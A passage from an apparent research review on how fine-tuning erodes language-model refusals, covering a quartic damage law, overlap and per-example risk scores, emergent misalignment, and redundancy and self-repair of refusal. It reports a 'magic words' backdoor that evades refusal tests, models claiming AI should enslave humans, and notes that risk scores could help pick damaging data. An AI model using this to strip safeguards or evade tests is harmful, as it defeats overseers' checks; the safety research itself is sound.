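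The researchers locate the failure in the final layer because copying that layer's activation from the original model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words. This is weak evidence, because after the final layer the model only converts the activation into probabilities. Copying it would therefore transfer the original model's preference wherever the damage had occurred.

### A straight path and a curved one

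*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes a mathematical reason why a smooth process might look like a sudden failure. It measures safe behavior by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals. For a small change of weights Δθ, the loss of safe behavior is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ **F** Δθ

**F** is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to moving the weights in each direction. The theory assumes that the predictions respond strongly in only a few directions. If there is one such direction, with sensitivity λ, and training has moved the weights a distance *y* along it, the loss is ½λ*y*².

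In the simpler case, training pushes the weights straight along the sensitive direction at speed *c*. After training time *t*, *y* = *ct* and the loss is ½λ*c*²*t*², so doubling the training time quadruples the loss.

In the other case, training starts at right angles to the sensitive direction, so it seems harmless, but the path bends. An example with two weights shows how. Let *x* be a weight that the new task needs and *y* a weight that refusal depends on, both measured from their original values. Suppose the error on the new task is

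*L* = −*x* − *bxy*

Training moves each weight in whichever direction lowers *L*, so *x* grows at a rate of 1 + *by* and *y* at a rate of *bx*. At the start *x* is zero, so *y* does not move. As *x* grows, changing *y* also begins to help with the new task. While both changes are small, *x* is about *t*, so *y* grows at a rate of about *bt* and reaches about ½*bt*². The loss of safe behavior is then about ⅛λ*b*²*t*⁴.

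The table uses λ = 2, *c* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.001, which make the two losses equal at a training time of 40.

| Training time | Straight path: distance | Straight path: loss | Curved path: distance | Curved path: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

On the curved path, the loss grows 16-fold each time the training time doubles. A developer who tested the model at time 10 would find less than half a percent of the loss at time 40, although the loss grows smoothly in between. If the loss stayed proportional to *t*ⁿ up to the half-dose, the steepness there would be *n*/2, which is 1 for the straight path and 2 for the curved one. The value for the curved path is close to the 2.4 that Chen and colleagues' data gave for the collapse of coding under noise.

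A *t*⁴ law would also make refusals of different requests fail close together. Suppose one request has a refusal margin of 1 and another has a margin of 16. If damage to both margins grows in proportion to *t*, the second refusal takes 16 times as long to fail as the first. If the damage grows as *t*⁴, the second takes only twice as long.

### How far the quartic law holds

The law describes only early training, because the approximation for the loss holds near the original weights. It cannot reliably predict the half-dose. It also assumes that the model starts out giving ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities, although an appendix shows that a weaker condition is enough. It further assumes that training begins almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and that its path then bends toward them. The damage that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls inevitable is inevitable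 only where these conditions hold. The researchers did not measure the bending in a real model because it would take too much computation.

The proof also has a gap, because its approximations leave an error that can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small. At *t* = 0.1, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001. The error could therefore cancel the guaranteed loss early in training, where the approximation is otherwise most accurate. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its loss is exactly quadratic in *y*. In a real model, the *t*⁴ law is a plausible mechanism that still needs to be proved or measured.

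The experiments test whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. None of them follows the loss over training time, so the exponent is untested. Using 100 safe answers, the researchers estimated **F** separately for each weight matrix and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found the same concentration, and it was stronger for refusals than for science questions.

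But that work also found that safety training made refusal less sensitive to changes in the weights, by a factor of about 100 in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training leaves refusal in a sharply curved region. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity rose again in the last layers, by a factor of 11 in one matrix of the final layer. Part of the initial fall may come from the method, because the researchers calculated sensitivity from gradients on examples from the safety training set, and a model produces small gradients on examples it has already learned.

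### The overlap score

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also proposes a score for how much a given training run has moved the weights in sensitive directions. For each weight matrix, the researchers take the change Δ*W*, compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection *P*, and compute

overlap score = (*P*Δ*W*)ᵀ **F** (*P*Δ*W*)

where Δ*W* is written out as one long list. This is the loss formula again without the factor of ½, so a high score predicts a large loss of safe behavior.

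They compared the score with actual harm after training two small models on seven datasets. A judge rated answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings. "Selected Alpaca" is a set of 100 harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers chose because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
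|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests and answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

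Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the two kinds of bad advice and the harmful data than for the first three datasets. The selected Alpaca examples did nearly as much damage as the bad advice, but the score did not distinguish them from harmless data. Under LoRA, the researchers found no clear correlation between score and harm. They suggest that LoRA changes which directions matter most, so sensitivities measured on the original model no longer apply. This is a serious limitation because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute.

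Calculating the score requires Δ*W*, which exists only after training, although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the dataset and **F**. A developer could therefore use it before running a refusal test, but not before training the model. The paper also states that every dataset made the models more harmful, but its results for Llama 3.2 with LoRA show no increase in harmfulness after training on summaries or mathematics.

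### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on subjects the fine-tuning data don't cover, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks...* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterward, 20% of its answers to a selected set of harmless questions were misaligned, including claims that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

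Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals are different failures. Betley and colleagues' misaligned models usually kept refusing explicitly harmful requests, and the models they trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Training on the financial and medical advice in the table above nevertheless made two small models much more willing to answer harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on similar financial advice and saw no strong effect on its responses to a standard set of harmful requests. Model size or training settings may explain the difference.

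Some researchers have reported an abrupt internal change during such training. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the phenomenon with a minimal, rank-1 LoRA and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. Rao and colleagues repeated the setup with Qwen2.5-14B. At each step, they compared the direction the LoRA weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. A sudden turn should produce a spike in this measure.

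They found a spike near step 200 in the first round of training, but no similar spike when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. The misalignment rate did not follow the spike either, and they conclude that the internal signal does not reliably predict the behavior. Their comparison is imperfect because the spike comes from the rank-1 runs and the misalignment curve they cite comes from runs with a larger LoRA, though they report that the pattern held in both setups.

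Betley and colleagues measured behavior more finely, testing Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten steps as they trained it on either flawed or secure code, with five random seeds for most comparisons. Besides sampling answers, they recorded the log-probability of misaligned choices, a continuous measure. It changed quickly at first in both kinds of run. After about 40 steps, it kept rising steadily with flawed code but leveled off or fell with secure code. The models' ability to write the kind of code they were training on diverged between the two kinds of run before step 40 and kept improving afterward, so stopping early would not have cleanly separated the new skill from the misalignment.

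Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found mostly smooth change. Across several models and datasets, misalignment usually rose logarithmically as the error on the narrow training data fell. They plotted misalignment against training error rather than training steps, so it could still change suddenly during training if the error fell suddenly. In some runs the error did drop quickly and then level off. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well with much less misalignment.

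The best evidence that an internal change comes before a behavioral one comes from varying the share of bad examples in the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, changing that share for each copy. They used a sparse autoencoder to track a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad examples than the behavior does, but because the experiment compares finished models, it does not show that the feature would rise earlier within a single training run.

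The same work found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, a model that had learned to write flawed code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, within 40 examples, and their model then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Other reports of quick recovery may need the same check for answer length.

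### Cumulative drift

A further group of studies explains the loss of refusals by the direction in which training moves the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first made two reference directions. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences, and took each copy's change in weights as a direction. The first is the danger direction *V*. They then trained the model on harmless data with LoRA and calculated at every step how far it had moved along *V*:

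*p*(*t*) = (θₜ − θ₀) · *V* / |*V*|

where θ₀ is the original set of weights and θₜ the set at step *t*.

When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, *p* rose throughout, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. This harmless training moved the model toward the state that harmful training produces, and apparently did not reverse the changes made by safety training. The result is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that harmful training and mathematics training change weights in overlapping directions.

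Most of the loss of safe behavior came after the drift had slowed. As *p* rose from 0 to 6, the average safety score of the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1. Llama 2 7B's safety score also fell slowly at first and then collapsed on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama 3.1 8B's score followed a similar pattern on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca, so the shape of the decline depends on the data as well as the model.

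Training runs of different lengths also suggest that the score falls faster as the model moves further along a danger direction. Qwen3-8B started with a score of about 5. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, it had moved about 8 units and scored 3.8. After 50,000 examples, it had moved about 12 units and scored −0.3. The score therefore fell by roughly 0.15 points per unit over the first 8 units and 1 point per unit over the next 4.

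Wang and colleagues take this as support for a safety basin that the model eventually leaves. Their safety score is continuous, but they used deterministic decoding, so the score could still have fallen steeply because many requests with similar margins switched at about the same time.

Their results also provide indirect evidence about the *t*⁴ law, and are the closest thing to a test of it so far. On a curved path, movement in the sensitive directions should start slowly and speed up. Movement along the danger direction started fast and slowed down, which looks more like the straight path. This does not refute the law, because the danger direction may not match the sensitive directions in **F**.

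### Scoring each training example

If drift toward danger causes the damage, some examples should contribute more than others. Wang and colleagues give each example a risk score. They calculate the update that the example alone would cause in each weight matrix, scale it to a length of 1, and subtract its movement along the safety direction from its movement along the danger direction. The risk score is the sum of these differences over all matrices. Without the scaling, short answers tend to score high whether or not they do more damage.

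To test the scores, they ranked the examples in each dataset from highest to lowest risk and took five sets of 1,000 at even intervals. The table shows the harmful-response rate after training on each set, with risk scored using one of the two danger directions they tried.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
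| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With both danger directions, the rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 tests, which earlier scoring methods rarely achieved. A simple alternative is to use a reward model to rate how safe each training answer is. This method ordered all five sets correctly in only one of six tests, but on average it separated the two extreme sets nearly as well (by 44 points, compared with 50).

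Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked examples correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion weights, so a developer could use a small model to screen data for a larger one. The scores also carried over from LoRA to full fine-tuning, although the highest-risk set then produced a harmful-response rate of only 10.7%. An attacker could use the same scores to pick the harmless-looking data that do the most damage.

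### What a developer could monitor

Screening the data is the only one of these checks that a developer can finish before training starts. During training, the useful measurement that needs the least compute is probably how strongly the model prefers refusing words to complying words at the first token of its reply, on a fixed set of harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used this measure to compare models before and after training. It needs only one token per request, and because it is continuous, it can give an early warning. Because Llama 2 lost its refusals so fast, the developer should take the first readings within a few updates and space later ones evenly by number of updates, not epochs.

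Betley and colleagues found that log-probabilities moved quickly at first even in the runs with secure code, so an alarm triggered by any change in them would also go off during harmless training. A parallel run on data known to be safe would show, for comparison, how much early movement to expect.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* recommends estimating how strongly the path will bend before training, tracking movement in the sensitive directions during training, and auditing the result afterward. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate still takes too much computation. Tracking is practical, since Wang and colleagues did it at every step, but a developer would have to determine separately for each model how much drift is too much. Once drift slows, it is also a poor guide to the remaining safety margin, because Qwen3-8B's refusals collapsed at that stage.

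Internal features can reveal problems that a behavioral test misses. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks, although that model scored zero on the misalignment test. The researchers first identified the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, but it also ranked among the 100 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most on the training data alone. A developer might therefore find such features without knowing what misbehavior to look for, though someone would still have to interpret them.

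Behavioral tests should report results by type of request. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data consistently weakened refusals most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. An average over all 11 categories would partly hide this unevenness. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before training to predict which questions would draw the worst answers afterward, explaining 20 to 50% of the variation. A developer could use such predictions to choose test questions.

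An attacker can defeat safety tests that use only plain harmful requests. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, and 100 ordinary refusals. The resulting model answered 4.2% of plain harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% of those that included the magic words.

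## What redundancy is and how it could be measured

A model can keep refusing after internal damage for several reasons. Redundancy means it has several mechanisms, each able to produce refusals if the others fail. Distribution means a single mechanism uses many parts of the model. Flatness means small changes to the weights have little effect on behavior. A wide safety basin is evidence of flatness, but a model can be flat without redundancy or distribution.

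### Redundancy, distribution and flatness

Three imaginary models have one of these properties each. All of them refuse a harmful request when a refusal signal is above 50.

- The redundant model has two neurons that each send a signal of 51, and it refuses if either signal is above 50. It can lose one neuron, but weakening both by 5% lowers each signal to about 48, and the model answers.
- The distributed model passes a signal of 100 through 50 parts in turn. Losing any part stops the signal. If every part passes on only 95% of what it receives, the signal falls to about 8.
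- The flat model has one neuron that sends a signal of 100. Weakening it by 5% leaves 95, but losing it ends refusal.

| Model | Parts | After losing one part | After weakening every part by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 | Refuses | Answers |
| Distributed | 50 | Answers | Answers |
| Flat | 1 | Answers | Refuses |

Slight weakening would make the flat model look the most robust, while removing single parts would favor the redundant one.

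Spreading a safety signal across many parts of a model protects against the loss of some parts only if the model can still behave safely with less than the full signal. Srivastava and Panda describe a simple case in which *D* layers contribute equally to the signal, so losing *d* of them leaves (*D* − *d*)/*D* of it. In their study of Gemma 2 9B, the 20 top-ranked heads are spread over 14 layers. If those layers contributed equally, the model could lose seven of them if it needed half of the signal, but none if it needed 95%. They note that real models rarely divide the signal so evenly.

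### What reliability theory predicts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One method is to do each calculation several times and take a majority vote, although the parts that count the votes are also unreliable, as Shannon (1958) explains in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*.

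Von Neumann published two ways around this in 1956. One combines unreliable networks in threes, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the machine, and the error rate cannot fall below a level set by the parts. The other, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle and reads the signal as 1 if nearly all the wires in the bundle carry a 1. In Shannon's example, a voting component is wrong once in 200 times, and multiplexing can reduce the error rate to 10⁻²⁰ by using 60,000 times as many parts. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) similarly shows that enough poor relays (electrically controlled switches), properly connected, can make a circuit as reliable as its designer wants.

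The simplest calculation assumes that damage disables each of *n* mechanisms independently with probability *p*, and that any one surviving mechanism is enough for refusal. Refusal then fails only if all of them do:

chance of failure = *p*ⁿ

With five mechanisms, the chance of failure is 3% when *p* is 0.5 and 59% when *p* is 0.9. If refusal instead needs a majority of the mechanisms to survive, adding more helps only when *p* is below 0.5. Going from 3 mechanisms to 101 lowers the chance of failure from 35% to about 2% when *p* is 0.4, but raises it from 65% to about 98% when *p* is 0.6.

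The table treats *p* as the dose and includes the half-dose and steepness of each damage curve.

| What refusal needs | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 | Half-dose | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only mechanism | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Any one of 5 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 59% | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| A majority of 3 | 35% | 50% | 65% | 97% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A majority of 101 | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 0.50 | 4.0 |

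When any one of *n* mechanisms is enough to keep behavior safe, the steepness of the collapse is *n*/2. Each extra mechanism therefore makes the collapse steeper, and it also increases the amount of damage needed to cause it. Under majority voting, extra mechanisms make the collapse steeper but don't change the amount of damage at which it happens.

Moore and Shannon proved an inequality that makes this more general, and *Processing and Transmission of Information*, a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also discusses it. Let *h*(*p*) be the chance that a system of identical, independent parts fails, and suppose that losing a part never helps. Then

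*p*(1 − *p*) · *h*′(*p*) ≥ *h*(*p*) · (1 − *h*(*p*))

where *h*′ is the slope of the failure curve. At the half-dose, *h* is 0.5, so the slope is at least 1/(4*p*(1 − *p*)), which is never less than 1. A single mechanism has a slope of exactly 1. No arrangement of such parts can therefore fail more gently at its half-dose than a single mechanism does.

Redundancy is thus a different goal from graceful degradation. A model could degrade gracefully if five mechanisms each handled a different fifth of all harmful requests. Its average refusal rate would fall in a straight line as *p* rose. But it would have no redundancy, because losing any one mechanism would end refusal for the requests it handled.

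Redundancy also hides damage from refusal tests. With five independent backups and a *p* of 0.5, damaged copies still refuse 97% of the time, although they have only 2.5 working mechanisms left on average. A developer would have to count the working mechanisms to see how close such a model is to failure.

### Common-cause failure

These gains depend on the mechanisms failing independently. Suppose that some event disables all of them at once with probability *c*. The chance of failure becomes

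*c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*ⁿ

If *c* is 10% and *p* is 0.5, five mechanisms fail together 13% of the time, instead of the 3% expected without common causes. Adding 15 more lowers this only to 10%, because further backups help very little once common causes account for most of the risk.

Von Neumann's problem with counting votes is an example of common-cause failure. Several mechanisms might detect a harmful request, but all of them must eventually make refusing words more probable. If they all do this through the same later component, losing that component disables them all. Similarly, if a mechanism and its backups share a direction in the activations, projecting out that direction can disable them together.

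Mechanisms that learn from the same refusal examples may also come to depend on the same early feature, such as one that responds to words associated with weapons. If rounding erased that feature, the mechanisms would fail together, even if they were in different layers and looked separate.

Further training may be an especially dangerous common cause of failure, because training a model to comply tends to weaken whatever is making it refuse at that moment. An inactive backup might be spared at first because it doesn't influence the answer. But if it began to produce refusals after the main mechanism weakened, the next updates would tend to weaken it too. Backups that work well against random losses might therefore only delay the effect of fine-tuning. None of the work on self-repair has tested this.

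### Self-repair in models not trained for it

Some redundancy seems to arise without any training for it. In self-repair, later components make up for part of the loss of an earlier one by changing their output. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that asked it to complete a fact. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the effect on the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's original answer.

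When the researchers disabled middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some examples, most of the response from attention came from a single later layer. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would reward a model for tolerating such damage.

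In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and tested the models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head raised the logit.

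Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than redundancy, because nothing takes over the missing head's work. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at around 30%, though they describe the figure as a share of the repair in one place and of the head's contribution in another.

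Another part comes from components that normally suppress the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like a repair of 0.7, although the model had no backup. The 70% figure in *The Hydra Effect* includes such changes.

Suppression of this kind is common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighboring layers was about −0.2, and the reversal grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output. Disabling a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the next layer's reversal.

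Better evidence of real backups comes from a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Some heads normally copy the name, and others copy it only when the first ones are missing. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copied names when given the input that the main heads usually get, which suggests that the backups can do the same job. But they also observed informally that heads for some basic operations, such as continuing a repeated pattern, do not seem to have self-repair.

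### Does refusal repair itself?

These experiments tested facts, names and ordinary text, not refusal, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how well refusal would recover. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusals after the same edit, but it did not measure self-repair in the models it studied.

Srivastava and Panda attribute their models' robustness to other components compensating for the removed heads. Setting the outputs of up to 20 top-ranked heads to zero changed at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model, and removing 20 random heads changed none. But they ranked the heads by attention to the system prompt, so the removed heads may have contributed little to refusal, leaving little to compensate for. Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head's output to zero can also distort the rescaling of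 the residual stream and even raise the correct logit. Replacing the output with one from another prompt would be a better test.

Prakash and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about refusal. They found backup features that switched on only after others were removed. Using a search, they identified 110 critical features in Llama 3.1 8B, of which 77 were inactive at first, and 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B, of which 1,656 were inactive at first. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random active features, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

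However, most of the backup features in Llama probably do not detect harm. After the researchers removed the active features, 74% of the backups switched on at tokens in the fixed prompt format, and about 97% of these did so at the start-of-text token. A token's activations in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the request cannot affect activations at the first token. The backups that switched on there may have done so as a side effect of the removal, although later layers could still have used their output to refuse.

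Redundancy may also take up capacity that a model could use for something else. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to 50%. The researchers suggest that each feature had to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which left room for fewer features. Larger networks were less affected, so backups for refusal might take up relatively little of a large language model's capacity. However, the networks in the experiment had at most 128 hidden neurons.

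### Three models for testing a measure

A useful measure of redundancy should distinguish backups from a single mechanism spread over many parts. Three more imaginary models, with nine attention heads each, can test whether a measure does this.

- The backup model has three groups of three heads. Each group can sustain refusal alone but needs all three of its heads. Only one group is active at a time, and the next becomes active when it fails.
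- The pooled model adds equal signals from all nine heads and refuses as long as at least seven remain.
- The single-mechanism model needs three particular heads for refusal. The other six do unrelated work.

| Measure | Backup | Pooled | Single mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest heads whose removal ends refusal | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rounds of search, removing one head each time | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rounds of search, removing three heads each time | 3 | 1 | 1 |
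| Separate groups of three heads that can sustain refusal alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |

### The smallest set whose removal ends refusal

A small set indicates a weak point, but a larger one does not prove redundancy, because the backup and pooled models both score 3. Removing heads at random helps to distinguish the two models. Removing any three heads ends refusal in the pooled model, but only 27 of the 84 possible sets of three have that effect in the backup model.

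The smallest set is also hard to find. Scoring heads one at a time would miss every relevant head in the backup and pooled models, and testing every set of three in a model with 1,024 heads would take about 178 million trials. Practical searches therefore give only an upper limit on the set's size, since a smaller one might exist.

Researchers already use this measure on refusal. Lesion studies by Wei and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues reported small sets of weights, heads or neurons whose removal ended most refusals. Prakash and colleagues tested features in blocks of five, starting with those closest to the refusal direction. They kept a block if removing it sufficiently changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as many refusals do. They then kept only the features that appeared in all three repetitions of the search.

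However, the result depends on the method. A different search in Llama 3.1 8B found a second set of features, and removing that set alone also ended refusal in 330 of 372 cases. The same approach worked in only eight cases in Gemma. If removing either set is enough to end refusal, neither can be a full backup for the other.

### Repeating the search after each loss

Repeated searches can find backups that are inactive in the intact model. In the backup model, a search finds and removes the three active heads, the next group takes over, and the search starts again. This takes three rounds, compared with one in the pooled model. But if each round removes only one head, both models take three rounds. The number of rounds is therefore meaningful only if researchers vary how much they remove in each round.

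*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) also used this measure. It applied a method that compares activations on similar harmful and harmless prompts, removes the 1% of neurons that differ most, and repeats the search on the damaged model. A judge scored how useful the model's answers were for causing harm, from 0 to 1. The original Llama 3 8B scored 0.66 after two rounds and 0.68 after five, so the later rounds added almost nothing.

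Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then tested a version trained to depend less on those neurons. Their cumulative score uses the most harmful answer to each request from any round so far. It was 0.11 after five rounds and 0.25 after both ten and fifteen, compared with 0.81 after five rounds for the original model. The search was therefore less effective on the new version, but this doesn't show whether the model had gained backups, and they say they did not directly measure the density of its safe behavior. A pooled signal with a larger margin could give the same result, as could safety neurons that the search failed to recognize.

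Fifteen rounds also remove 15% of the neurons, so part of the low harm score could reflect lost capability.

### Each mechanism acting alone

The most direct test of redundancy is to leave one mechanism working, disable the others and count the refusals. In the backup model, each group of three heads preserves all refusals on its own, whereas no group of three preserves any in the pooled model.

In a real model, researchers could test whether one refusal mechanism is enough to produce refusal on its own by disabling the others, replacing their activations with those from a similar harmless request. This should damage the model's general ability less than setting the mechanisms' outputs to zero. Researchers would need to disable all the other refusal mechanisms, since any they missed could make a weak one look sufficient.

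Researchers should measure redundancy by counting how many mechanisms are sufficient for refusal on each request. An average refusal rate for each mechanism doesn't show how much the mechanisms overlap. If two mechanisms each preserve 60% of refusals when they act alone, both might be sufficient for the same 60% of requests, or they might overlap on as few as 20%. Only the requests in the overlap have a backup.

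This measure is still mostly untried on refusal, but Prakash and colleagues ran a related test. They strengthened the backup features in Gemma and Llama while the models answered harmless requests. At lower strengths, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to discuss meditation at all. The only effect on Llama was that it repeated the word "no" in some answers. The test shows that the features can cause refusals in Gemma, but not that they could keep it refusing harmful requests without the main mechanism.

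### Failures that occur together

Counting mechanisms gives too optimistic a picture if they tend to fail together. Suppose that damage disables each of two mechanisms with probability *p*, and that their failures have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail together. The chance of losing both is

*p*² + ρ · *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, both mechanisms fail 25% of the time when they are independent and 45% of the time when their failures have a correlation of 0.8. A model with only one mechanism would fail 50% of the time, so at that correlation the second mechanism adds very little protection.

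Researchers could estimate the correlation by making a few hundred damaged copies of a model and testing each mechanism alone in every copy. They should calculate it separately at each dose. Suppose that half of the copies receive light damage, with a *p* of 0.1, and half receive heavy damage, with a *p* of 0.9. Even if the mechanisms fail independently at both doses, pooling the two groups gives a correlation of 0.64, because both mechanisms usually survive light damage and usually fail under heavy damage.

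This measure is only a proposal, and it requires being able to test each mechanism alone. Its main advantage is that researchers could use it to compare kinds of damage. For example, if *p* is 0.5 in each case and the correlation between two mechanisms is 0.1 under random noise and 0.9 under fine-tuning, both mechanisms would fail in 27.5% of the noisy copies and 47.5% of the fine-tuned ones, so the second mechanism would be a useful backup against noise but almost no help against fine-tuning.

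## Training safe behavior to be redundant

Ordinary refusal training does little to encourage backup mechanisms for refusal, so several groups of researchers have damaged models during training and rewarded them for still refusing. The resulting models usually keep refusing under more damage of the same kind. It is less clear whether they have gained backups, and how much of the improvement comes from the extra safety training that accompanies the damage.

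### Switching off attention heads at random

After their lesion experiments, Huang and colleagues developed a training method, attention-head dropout, to spread refusal over more heads. They gave each model 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones from Alpaca, and used the model's own responses as training targets. Training then treats the two kinds of example differently:

1. For a harmful instruction, the software switches off each head in every layer with a probability of 0.5. It doubles the output of the remaining heads, so the expected signal stays the same size.
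2. The damaged model processes the instruction, and the software calculates the error *L*_harmful, which is low if the damaged model still makes the refusal probable.
3. For a harmless instruction, all heads stay on, and the software calculates *L*_harmless in the same way.
4. The software adjusts the weights to reduce 0.2 · *L*_harmful + 0.8 · *L*_harmless.

Each pass switches off a different random set of heads, so a refusal that depends on a few heads will often fail during training. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 512 are off at a time. This is severe damage, since the original models became incoherent after losing around 200 of their highest-scoring heads. Huang and colleagues chose a high rate because finished models already concentrate refusal in a few heads. They report that rates of 0.1 or 0.3 could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ordinary ability.

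After training, they calculated a new refusal direction for each model and repeated the lesion experiment. The harmful-response rate rose much more gradually as they removed heads. This suggests that training distributed refusal across heads more than it made refusal redundant, because a model with several full backups should keep refusing for longer and then fail quickly. Larger refusal margins could also have slowed the rise.

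The trained models also resisted jailbreaks. One attack that adapts its prompts to the target succeeded on every request against all four original models, but on only 0% to 4% of requests after training. Qwen2 remained the most vulnerable, answering 21% of requests under another attack. Scores on seven tests of ordinary ability changed little, with the largest loss being 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on science questions. On a set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the refusal rate rose from 79% to 81% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

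But Huang and colleagues do not report results for a model given the same training without dropout, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from dropout and how much came from the 256 additional safety examples.

### Removing the most important neurons in stages

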